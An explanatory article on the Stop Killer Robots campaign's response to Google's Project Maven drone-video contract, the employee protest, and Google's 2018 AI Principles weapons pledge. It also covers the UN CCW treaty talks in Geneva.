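# How Stop Killer Robots responded to Google's Project Maven exit and AI Principles

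## The campaign, its treaty demand and Google's Pentagon contract

Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations. It wants a treaty against weapons that would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It usually addresses governments, since only they can make treaties. In March 2018 it also wrote to Google, after journalists revealed that the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone video under Project Maven. That June, Google decided to let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. The campaign judged each of these developments by the treaty demand it had been making of states since 2013.

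Seven organisations founded the coalition at a meeting in New York in October 2012 and launched it in London on 23 April 2013. Its coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who still held the post in 2018. Wareham and several of the member organisations had worked on the treaties that banned antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Jody Williams, one of the campaign's main spokespeople, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine effort. These campaigners had seen weapons banned over the objections of large military powers and expected to do it again. By August 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) counted 75 member organisations in 32 countries. The campaign's press advisory that month, *Sixth International Meeting on Killer Robots Opens at UN Geneva* (2018), put the number at 76.

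In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the campaign argued that machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians on a changing battlefield, or to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. It said that if a machine killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer should be held responsible. It also warned that one country's deployment would push others to follow, and that leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily. Williams added that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". This objection applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes, whereas the argument about poor judgement would weaken if machines became better at telling people apart.

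### What the campaign wanted to ban

Fully autonomous weapons are also called "killer robots" or, as diplomats prefer, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". At the campaign's launch, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, another of its spokespeople, said they are "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that, once launched, find and attack targets with no further human involvement.

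The campaign wanted to prohibit drones whose software chooses which targets to attack. For example, someone might send such a drone to patrol an area with instructions to destroy enemy vehicles, and its software would decide which truck is an enemy vehicle and attack it. The treaty the campaign was asking for would not have covered a drone whose pilot watches the video feed at a ground station, decides that a particular truck is an enemy vehicle, and fires a missile at it, although many of the campaign's members had complaints about that kind of drone as well.

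*Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018), a briefing note the campaign wrote for diplomats, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that performs three "critical functions" without meaningful human control: identifying targets, selecting them, and engaging them, which means applying force. Control is meaningful only if the technology is predictable, the user has the relevant information, and a person can exercise judgement and intervene in time. The control must also extend to each individual attack. Designing the system or merely launching it is not enough, because the laws of war place duties on commanders for every attack they order.

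Under the same note, a missile that uses sensors to home in on an object need not count as fully autonomous if a commander has already identified that object as the target and keeps control over the attack as a whole. On this point the campaign's definition was narrower than that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC (2016) defined an autonomous weapon as any that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", and accepted that this included some weapons already in service.

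In 2013 the campaign had spoken of weapons that act "without any human intervention". Its later wording is more demanding but also harder to apply. An operator who approves each strike a computer proposes has intervened, but if that operator has two seconds to decide and no way to check the proposal, the campaign's three conditions suggest that the control is not meaningful. It is unclear how much time and information would be enough. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, a record of that spring's talks, acknowledged that states had "divergent views" on what the phrase meant and proposed to settle them in the treaty negotiations. Treaties are normally written this way, but it meant asking states to commit to a prohibition before they knew exactly what it would cover.

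### The talks in Geneva

States were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on particular weapons. In 2018 it had five protocols and 125 member states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. One of the protocols gave the campaign an encouraging precedent, because members had used it in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons pre-emptively. According to the campaign's *Five years of campaigning, CCW continues* (2018), members agreed at the end of 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met in November 2017 and met again in April and August 2018. None of these meetings was a negotiation, and the talks had no agreed goal.

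The campaign wanted the CCW's members to agree in November 2018 to start negotiating, and to finish a treaty by the end of 2019. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal by objecting. Elvira Rosert, writing for the Hamburg peace-research institute IFSH in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), calls this a de facto veto and shows that the practice rests more on habit than on any written rule. Delegates adopted the original convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and later meetings followed the example. The UN's lawyers advised in 1995 that members were free to choose another procedure.

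Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts two earlier cases in which supporters of a ban gave up on the CCW and negotiated elsewhere. After a CCW review conference in 1995–96 produced only a complicated set of restrictions on landmines, Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban, and they finished it in under a year. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to act in 2006. States had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiations, and the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if they could not agree. A treaty does not bind states that don't join it, however, and China, Russia and the United States joined neither. Human Rights Watch maintains that the bans worked anyway, by stigmatising the weapons and by getting members to destroy more than 55 million mines. Rosert is less comfortable with a separate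 process, because opponents who sit through years of argument in a shared forum sometimes change their position, and they cannot be persuaded that way if supporters negotiate elsewhere. The campaign kept the option open, advising states in its 2018 briefing note to look at other routes if the CCW was "not up to this task".

Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the call for a ban at the April 2018 meeting, which 84 countries attended, bringing the total to 26. China's delegation told the campaign, however, that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating any new law, and under the consensus practice any one of them could have blocked a treaty. Wareham reported that about two dozen other states, most of them European, also saw no need for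 new law for the time being, although the campaign's May list of opponents had only twelve.

Which countries took each side matters more than the totals. The campaign's briefing note named six countries whose militaries were using or developing weapons with decreasing levels of human control: the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom. Five of them are on the May list of opponents, and the exception is China, with its reservation. Most of the 26 supporters had no such weapons to give up.

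States agreed more on the principle. Virtually every state that spoke in April accepted that people must keep some form of control over the use of force. The United States already had its own policy, a Defense Department directive of November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2013) read it as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for lethal decisions and described it as the world's first moratorium on such weapons. But the directive ran for ten years at most, and senior officials could waive it. The campaign saw this as a reason for binding law, since a department can withdraw its own policy.

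### Project Maven and what Google did for it

Project Maven began because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, created the programme by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was to automate part of the review of drone footage from the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The programme used computer vision. People label objects in many images, and a machine-learning program trains on these examples until it can recognise similar objects in new footage. The finished software marks what it finds and alerts an analyst.

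Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor, the officer in charge, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017) that the software would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. On the campaign's main concern, he said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". The programme moved quickly by military standards, and by December 2017 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was describing its successful use against ISIS.

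Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract that ran to March 2019. The work went through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and Google's name did not appear on the main award. The terms prevented either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent. Most Google staff did not hear of the contract until late February 2018, and the public learned of it in early March from Gizmodo and The Intercept.

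According to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) in Fortune, a Google spokesperson then said the military was using TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, with unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". This was accurate but incomplete, because it left out much of Google's work. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) cited an internal timeline that showed Google engineers continually improving the product with the military, including its user interface. A Google team had visited Beale Air Force Base in California in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use it. The software was to detect and classify objects and, to a limited extent, track them, and the team was considering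 "more challenging use-cases".

Accounts of the contract's value also differ. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told a staff meeting that it was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team had put the whole deal at $25–30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, and SiliconANGLE likewise reported that the contract could grow to that size. Black's wording is less clear, and she may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme. Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the emails. Even the highest figure was small compared with the contract Google hoped to win next, a Pentagon cloud-computing deal worth $10 billion over ten years. Black called Maven "directly related" to that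 deal.

Maven's software was not a killer robot by the campaign's own definition, because it fired no weapons and people reviewed what it flagged. But it did automate part of identifying targets, which is one of the three critical functions. Castelino (2018) wrote in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, that Google's work "could help set the stage for fully autonomous drone strikes". That claim is about where the technology might lead, and getting there would take several further steps, including a decision to remove the analyst.

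### The employees' protest

Google's employees objected to the company building technology for war, whether or not it was autonomous. In early April 2018 they published a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) printed in full. They began by stating their belief that "Google should not be in the business of war", and demanded that Google cancel Project Maven and adopt and enforce a clear policy that neither the company nor its contractors will "ever build warfare technology". Greene had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

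The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. Its second demand, a ban on "warfare technology", went well beyond the campaign's proposed treaty. It would stop a company from building targeting software for a drone with a human pilot, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow. But the employees were asking for a promise from Google alone, while the campaign wanted a law for every state.

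About a dozen employees went further and resigned. Several explained their reasons to Gizmodo (2018), which knew of no earlier mass resignation at Google over a business decision. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should do no military work at all. Others complained that executives had stopped listening to staff. Google had been promising a policy on military uses of machine learning since the news broke, but it still had not produced one in mid-May, when the employees were resigning. Despite the protest, Google's defenders could still argue that because TensorFlow was free, the Pentagon could go on using it whether or not Google took the money or offered any help.

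## The campaign's appeals to Google, March to May 2018

A week after the press revealed Google's part in Project Maven, Wareham wrote to Sergey Brin, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, and to Sundar Pichai. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) sent the letter by fax. It is dated 13 March, though the campaign later gave its date as 12 March. Wareham did not ask Google to cancel Maven, which the company's employees would soon demand.

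Wareham made three requests. The first was for Google to explain why it was involved in Maven and what its "policies and safeguards" for machine-learning technology were. Google's spokesperson had said the week before that the company was still developing them. The request was fairly urgent because the Pentagon was about to widen the programme. Pellerin's article on an October 2017 meeting with contractors, *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*, described a second phase that would go beyond drone video to the "enormous volume of data" available to the department.

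Wareham also invited Google to publicly support a ban treaty, whether states negotiated it in the CCW or elsewhere. Finally, she asked Google to adopt a policy committing it never to engage in "work aimed at the development and acquisition" of fully autonomous weapons.

This last request was easy to grant because it covered only projects "aimed at" building killer robots. Maven's aim was to help analysts get through their video, so Google could have adopted the policy and kept the contract. The policy would have kept Google from knowingly joining a project to build killer robots, but it would have done little about Wareham's worry that Maven software written for one purpose might end up serving another.

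### From labelling objects to choosing targets

Wareham wrote that identifying objects with AI "could quickly blur" into identifying targets, and that those targets could then become the basis for using lethal force. In the first stage of this argument, the software labels what appears in the video, such as a truck, a building or a person, and an analyst works out whether it has any military importance. In the next stage, the software's labels replace some of the analyst's judgment. The military might train the software to pick out the kind of truck that fighters use, or analysts might get used to treating whatever it marks as a candidate for attack. In the last stage, commanders order strikes based on the mark, or a drone carries them out by itself. Someone might still have to press a button, but they would not have meaningful control unless they could properly check what the software had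 marked.

The campaign repeated the argument in May in its post *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, adding that letting machines determine what is a target would be "an unacceptably broad use of the technology". Neither text explains why the military would let this happen. A group of academics gave a reason that month in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter to Google from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers. They expected commanders who found the software reliable to be tempted to weaken or drop human review. They also cited a report in Defense One, a news site covering the US military, that the Pentagon planned to install image-analysis software on the drones themselves, including armed ones. From there, they wrote, it was "just a short step" to drones that kill without human supervision.

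Putting the software on an armed drone would remove a technical obstacle, but whether the remaining step to autonomous weapons is short depends on the Pentagon, whose policy at the time restricted them. The Department of Defense memo that founded Maven only partly supports the campaign's argument, since it lists other areas of intelligence work where the technology would be used next and does not mention weapons. Colonel Cukor, who ran the programme, was less careful about the distinction. The Department of Defense reported that he told a conference in 2017 that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". He may have been speaking loosely, because he went straight on to discuss analysts' workload, and in the same talk he ruled out AI selecting targets any time soon.

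Google replied to Wareham in April with a short statement, which the campaign's May post reproduces. Most of it repeated what the spokesperson had told reporters in March, that the work was "non-offensive", relied on open-source software and unclassified data, and flagged images for a person to review. Google added that any of its cloud customers could use the same software, and that it intended the technology to save lives and spare people "highly tedious work". The statement did not mention a treaty or the promised safeguards, although the campaign said it was still in dialogue with Google.

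"Non-offensive" is the most doubtful part. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) reported that Google's team was helping analysts interpret drone images "to better target bombing strikes" against ISIS. It also reported that analysts had already used Maven for drone strikes in the Middle East about six months after the programme was announced. This reporting does not prove that Google's models contributed to any particular strike, because Google had joined only that September and other contractors were involved. But it does suggest that Google described what its software did, which was to flag images, and left out why the military wanted them flagged.

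Google's remark about unclassified data was also narrow. It can only have referred to Google's own share of the work, because Cukor had said that people were labelling Maven's training data on both classified and unclassified networks. The data used to train a model also does not determine where the military may later run it.

Google and the campaign mostly did not contradict each other, though. Wareham had warned of a drift toward autonomous weapons and never claimed that Maven already was one. Google described how the Pentagon was using the software in the spring of 2018 but made no promise about later years, and probably could not have made one. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* pointed out that a company that helps a military with a harmless problem cannot ensure that the program will not later be used to kill. If so, even honest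 assurances from Google could not settle Wareham's question, and only a rule binding the military could do so.

### Google's own words

Much of Wareham's letter consisted of statements that people at Google had already made. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) quotes Pichai as saying at Davos in January 2018 that "countries need to demilitarize AI". CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes him as adding that "global multilateral frameworks" were the only way to solve some of the deeper issues. Taken literally, this went further than the campaign did, since an agreement to demilitarise AI would rule out Maven as well as killer robots. Google had been working on Maven for about four months when Pichai spoke, but his remarks were about what countries should do, and he made no promise on Google's behalf.

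Wareham's quotation from Eric Schmidt was much weaker evidence. Schmidt had been Alphabet's executive chairman until December 2017 and, as Wareham acknowledged, still chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to the letter, when someone at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018 asked Schmidt about a ban on fully autonomous weapons, he answered that the technologies had "serious errors in them" and that such weapons should not be "put in charge of command and control".

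Defense News' *Former Google exec AI movie death scenarios one to two decades away* (2018) printed Schmidt's remarks at greater length. There he was talking about AI in general, and his example was an aeroplane flown by a computer. He put the "movie-inspired death scenarios" one to two decades away and proposed to worry about them "in a while". He objected that AI still made too many mistakes, an objection that would no longer apply once it made fewer. The campaign knew that Schmidt had not endorsed a ban, because its February post *Munich Security Conference* had said that he "didn't express support for legally-binding measures". Wareham left that qualification out of the letter to Google. A US government commission led by Schmidt later recommended against a treaty ban, according to *Autonomous Weapons Gain Support*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

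Google's researchers were more useful to the campaign. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind, had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) with 21 of his staff. In May the campaign added three well-known names from elsewhere in Google: Peter Norvig, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", mainly because they feared an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare raw materials, so once a major power began making them, they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and soon reach terrorists and dictators. They also pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

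Wareham made the 2015 open letter sound more like a personal pledge than it was. In the letter to Google, Wareham wrote that the signatories affirmed that they themselves had no interest in building AI weapons, but they had signed a statement that "most AI researchers" have none. The open letter also expressly excluded remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions", so a Google researcher could have signed it and worked on Maven in 2017 without obvious inconsistency, at least while analysts and pilots still made those decisions.

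DeepMind's submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2016 was the campaign's best evidence. Wareham's letter quotes the laboratory's statement, "We support a ban by international treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems". DeepMind defined these as weapons that find targets and use lethal force against them "without meaningful human control", the campaign's own standard, and urged the British government to support all efforts towards a ban. The submission had little visible effect in Britain. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published that October, cited DeepMind only for raising the role of AI in such weapons, and recorded that the government was "not convinced of the value" of new guidelines or legislation. But the submission left Google in an awkward position, because one of its own laboratories had publicly endorsed the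 treaty and Wareham was asking the parent company to do the same. DeepMind's view did not commit Google, and by late May Google had taken no position.

### Why a promise was not enough

The campaign would still have wanted the treaty if Google had adopted the policy Wareham recommended. Wareham had given the reasons a few days before writing to Google, in an essay on the Munich conference that focused on states. A German general, Ludwig Leinhos, had said in Munich that Germany had "no intention of procuring" fully autonomous weapons, and some observers took this to mean that Germany now supported a ban. Wareham disagreed, because a government that does not intend to buy a weapon has not committed itself to outlawing it, and because Germany had not made clear what it meant by a fully autonomous weapon or how much human control it thought necessary. Wareham called such statements a step in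 the right direction but "insufficient". Codes of conduct and greater openness from programmers "might sound appealing", Wareham wrote, but could not replace new law, meaning a treaty together with national legislation.

Most of this also applies to companies. A company can change its policy as easily as a government can, and Google did not define "non-offensive", which left much room for interpretation. A company's promise is also weaker than a government's in one way, because the Pentagon can hire another company. But a promise from Google would have taken effect immediately, while the United States opposed any new treaty and could have declined to join one, as it had with landmines. In the short run, a Google policy might therefore have restrained American work on autonomous weapons more than a treaty would. This is a good reason to ask for both, as Wareham did.

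In the second half of May, while Google was still working on its principles, the campaign published a post applying its view of voluntary statements to business. It wrote that ethical principles mean "little" if a company fails to act on the problems that military AI raises, and that responsible companies should publicly back the growing calls for states to negotiate a ban treaty. By then the campaign was also asking Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to endorse a ban and commit never to help develop fully autonomous weapons, as the robotics company Clearpath had already done.

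Amazon looked like the most promising of the three. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had said in April that autonomous weapons were "genuinely scary" and had proposed a multilateral treaty. The campaign welcomed this, though it described his proposal as a treaty to regulate the weapons. Such a treaty might permit many of the systems the campaign wanted to prohibit. The post mentions no statement on the subject by Microsoft or Oracle.

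### The academics' letter

The academics published the ICRAC open letter on 14 May. More than 800 people had signed it by the time of the campaign's post, and 1,179 had signed by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods that Maven used, and Noel Sharkey, the campaign's own spokesperson. They asked Google to pledge not to develop, make, trade or use autonomous weapons, or help anyone else do so, and to support efforts to ban them. These requests matched the campaign's programme, in slightly stronger words. The signatories went beyond that programme by also calling on Google to end the Maven contract, develop no military technology at all, and keep its users' personal data out of military operations.

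These further demands rested on objections that had little to do with autonomy. The United States was carrying out "signature strikes", attacking people because their behaviour on surveillance video fitted a pattern, without necessarily knowing who they were. The academics wrote that the legality of these strikes was in question, and that the military had been known to class adult men in general as militants. In their view, more accurate image recognition would not help, because the problem was how the military decided whom to treat as an enemy. Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the letter, told the Future of Life Institute that the greatest concern was more "profiling and guilt by association". This would be a serious objection to Maven even if a human carefully approved every strike, and the campaign's treaty would not have addressed it.

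The academics' fear about personal data was more speculative. They gave no evidence that Google had handed any to the Pentagon, and wrote only of what would follow "should Google decide" to do so. Their point about whom Google serves was stronger. In *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*, a Guardian article of 16 May, Asaro and two others who had helped write the letter asked whether a company with access to the lives of billions of people should "bolster one country's military dominance".

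The Future of Life Institute noted that academic pressure had worked about a month earlier, when researchers boycotted the South Korean university KAIST over its work on autonomous weapons. The campaign welcomed the academics' support. In its May post, it mentioned their demands about the treaty and personal data but left out their demand that Google end its Project Maven contract.

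## The response to Google's exit and weapons pledge, 2018 and 2019

On Friday 1 June 2018, Diane Greene told Google's cloud staff at their weekly meeting that the company would not renew its Project Maven contract. Work would continue until the contract expired in March 2019, and The Intercept reported that Google had not promised to forgo other military AI contracts. Three people described Greene's explanation to Gizmodo. According to the passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said Google would not choose Maven again because the backlash had been "terrible for the company". Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, likewise wrote in The New York Times that Google hoped to head off a staff rebellion.

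Google published its AI Principles on 7 June, calling them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. They set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and list four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The list includes the weapons pledge, under which Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or for any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google added that it would keep working with armed forces and governments "in many other areas", such as search and rescue, recruitment, training and cybersecurity. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) described the standards as more precise than the general principles other technology firms had accepted.

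### What Google granted

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added an update to its May post saying that Google staff had forwarded the principles to Wareham and thanked the campaign for its input. The update contains no opinion on the pledge, but in the Arms Control Association's magazine, Castelino quoted Wareham as saying that the campaign "welcomes Google's pledge". Castelino also reported that the campaign had nudged Google to support a ban treaty publicly and to invite Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to do the same.

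Of the three requests Wareham had made in March, Google fully granted only the one for a policy against working on fully autonomous weapons. Its pledge went further than that request because it covered weapons regardless of their autonomy, so it also ruled out guidance software for a missile that a human pilot aims and fires. In this respect, Google's position was closer to that of its employees, who had demanded an end to all "warfare technology", than to the campaign's.

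The wording does not make clear whether the condition about injuring people applies to weapons as well or only to the "other technologies". If it applies to both, Google could have built AI for a system that shoots down incoming missiles. But Google also wrote, without any condition, that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons", so it probably did not intend that exception.

Wareham had also asked Google to explain its part in Maven and its safeguards. Google had now published its principles, but it did not mention Maven in them or explain who would decide whether a project broke them. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Gizmodo that Google should commit to independent and transparent review. Peter Asaro of ICRAC, which had helped found the campaign, similarly said that how Google "enacts these principles" would matter more than the statement.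 Stanford CIS reproduced his remarks in *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*.

Google gave Wareham no support for the treaty and referred to international law only as a limit on its own projects. The pledge therefore bound only Google, which could withdraw it. Google had promised in June "a willingness to adapt our approach", and a later edition of its *AI Principles* ended the list of excluded applications by saying that "this list may evolve". Google removed the pledge in 2025.

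### Would Maven have broken the pledge?

If the Pentagon had offered Google the same contract again in July 2018, Google's software would have marked a truck in drone footage, an analyst would have decided whether fighters were using the truck, and a commander might then have ordered a strike. Because the software is not a weapon, whether the AI Principles allowed the contract would have depended on the software's "principal purpose or implementation".

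Google could have argued that the software's purpose was to spare analysts from watching so much video, and that it did not "directly" facilitate injury because an analyst, a commander and a pilot all came between the label and the strike. A critic could have replied that the military wanted the labels to find people to bomb, and that "implementation" must mean what the customer does with the software, whatever its developers intended. Google's reading fits the wording better, since injury has to be the *principal* purpose and the link has to be direct. The critic would have a much stronger case if the military mainly used the software to choose targets, but Google might never learn of that use.

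The principles also listed factors Google would consider when a technology has several uses, including how "adaptable to a harmful use" it is and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building something to order. Both factors count against Maven. Wareham's concern was that someone would adapt it, and Google's engineers had been working with the military to tailor it. But Google had committed only to weighing these factors, so a project could do badly on them and still go ahead.

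Amnesty International, a member of the campaign's steering committee, wanted Google to settle whether Maven complied with its new principles. In *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles*, Abdul Rahim argued that if Maven contravened the principles, Google had "no excuse not to cancel the contract immediately", and that if Google thought Maven complied, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes". Abdul Rahim thought that even waiting until 2019 to end the work was too long, because it might implicate Google in unlawful drone strikes.

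A third possibility is that Google thought Maven violated its new rules but felt bound to finish the job. Its cloud business responded to calls for cancellation by writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". This would be a poor excuse if the strikes were unlawful, but it is an ordinary reason for a company to finish nine more months of work. Still, most of the evidence points to Abdul Rahim's loophole. Google had insisted all spring that its Maven work was "non-offensive", and the pledge would not have covered work of that description. Greene had also attributed the exit to the backlash rather than to any conflict with Google's values.

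In March 2019, as the Maven contract ended, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud-computing service. The Intercept, which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. Google would no longer supply AI to Maven but would still supply computing power. This did not break its pledge not to "design or deploy AI" for weapons, which did not cover renting out servers.

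The principles did have some effect on Google's business, though. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, which its defence sales team had hoped Maven would help it win. Fortune (2018) reported that Google withdrew because it wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several bidders and because it was not certain that the contract would be in line with the AI Principles. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered.

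### DeepMind signs a different pledge

On 18 July the Future of Life Institute announced another pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations among the signatories, including Google DeepMind. About 2,400 individuals also signed, including Demis Hassabis. The signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone who did.

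This pledge covered fewer weapons than Google's. As Conn explained, it left out the drones of the time, because people controlled them, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. On its own, it would have allowed DeepMind to write targeting software for a drone with a human pilot. But it ruled out more kinds of involvement. Google had promised only not to design or deploy AI for weapons, while the July signatories also promised not to trade in autonomous weapons or support anyone else's work on them.

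The signatories also called on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against these weapons, a call Google had not made. Such laws might be weaker than a ban treaty, but DeepMind had already endorsed a treaty in 2016, so it had now made both commitments that Wareham wanted from its parent company.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that AI leaders were "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". He gave the companies too much credit, since an army could still hire a firm that had not signed the pledge, or use its own engineers.

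### Pressing states in Geneva

The campaign took the news about Google to the CCW meeting that opened on 27 August. In its press release that day, *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018), it said that calls for action on killer robots had "multiplied" since April. Its five examples included an offer by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to help states draw up "legally binding arrangements", and the Belgian parliament's endorsement of a ban. More than 200 organisations had signed the July pledge by then. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had also argued in a report that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that requires states to judge new weapons by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers them.

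The remaining example, Google's AI Principles, does not really belong in this list, because Google had made a promise about its own conduct and had not called on states to act.

In *Address killer robot concerns by creating new law*, an article in a newsletter for the meeting, Wareham (2018) also cited Google among the developments that states should note, and urged them to "heed the call" for a treaty. Wareham quoted Google's promise not to deploy AI that causes "overall harm", but left out its exception for cases where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and did not mention that Google would keep working with the military. Delegates who knew the principles only from Wareham's summary would have thought them stricter than they were.

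Wareham still held that promises could not replace a treaty. In the campaign's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), Wareham told delegates on 29 August that "nothing less than a ban treaty" would do. This position is consistent with citing Google, because a company's refusal to make weapons can be evidence of what people in the industry find acceptable, even though it does not stop a state from acquiring them. Such evidence may also support the argument from the Martens Clause, which depends partly on the public conscience. The programme for the campaign's lunchtime briefing on 28 August included both the clause and the private sector's views.

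Amr Gaber, a Google software engineer who had helped write the employees' letter, spoke at that briefing. The campaign's flyer, *Ethical Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2018), credited Gaber and several coworkers with action that "led to Google's recent pledge". In *Transcript of UN remarks by Amr Gaber at CCW 2018/28/8* (2018), Gaber, speaking for himself and not for Google, mocked the idea that with Google's principles in place "everything's going to be fine", and told the delegates, "That's not going to be enough."

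Gaber's best argument was that employees cannot object to work that breaks the company's principles if they don't know what the work is for, and that people outside the company know even less. After the principles came out, whistleblowers revealed Dragonfly, Google's project for a censored search engine in China, and some of its engineers had not known what they were building. Gaber had likewise learned of Maven from colleagues who shared the news on internal forums. Gaber therefore asked governments to protect whistleblowers, and said that Google employees were demanding public oversight and a share in the company's decisions.

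Gaber also pointed to the technology's mistakes. In 2015 Google's image recognition had classified Black people as gorillas, and the company responded by stopping the software from using that label. Amazon's facial recognition had matched 28 members of the US Congress with criminal suspects. Gaber reasoned that imperfect people working with imperfect data will always produce imperfect programs, and that no program should therefore authorise a killing. The examples show that such software can fail badly, but soldiers also make mistakes, so a supporter of autonomous weapons could accept Gaber's points about errors and still ask whether the weapons would make fewer than soldiers do.

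According to *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018), Asaro told the same briefing that "the private sector is asking states to take action and ban killer robots". That was a fair description of some companies, such as Clearpath, but not of Google. Delegates seem to have wanted to hear more from people who knew the technology. An ICT4Peace observer thought the tech sector was underrepresented in the debate and noted that state representatives warmly welcomed another group's technical briefing that week (ICT4Peace, 2018).

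The states did not agree to negotiate. ICT4Peace reported that the talks ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning, and that the group rejected both a binding instrument and a political declaration. It settled on ten "possible guiding principles". Wareham told Global News that these were not binding, and blamed countries such as the United States and Russia for the outcome. Both had rejected new law in April, before Google made its pledge, and had not changed their positions. In November the CCW's members agreed only to keep talking.

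### How much the campaign influenced Google

In its *Report on Activities 2018*, the campaign wrote that Google had issued its principles following "employee protests and consultations with the campaign coordinator". The campaign gave the order of events but did not state that the protests or consultations led Google to issue the principles. Wareham had been in touch with Google, which replied in April and sent its thanks in June, but the thanks do not show which of Wareham's suggestions, if any, Google used.

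The text of the principles shows little sign of Wareham's influence. Google promised that its AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", but this promise covered all its technology. The weapons pledge does not use the campaign's term, fully autonomous weapons, or its standard of meaningful human control. Before Wareham first wrote, Google had already told reporters that it was working on a policy, so it might well have published some rules without the campaign. Wareham had never asked Google to leave Maven.

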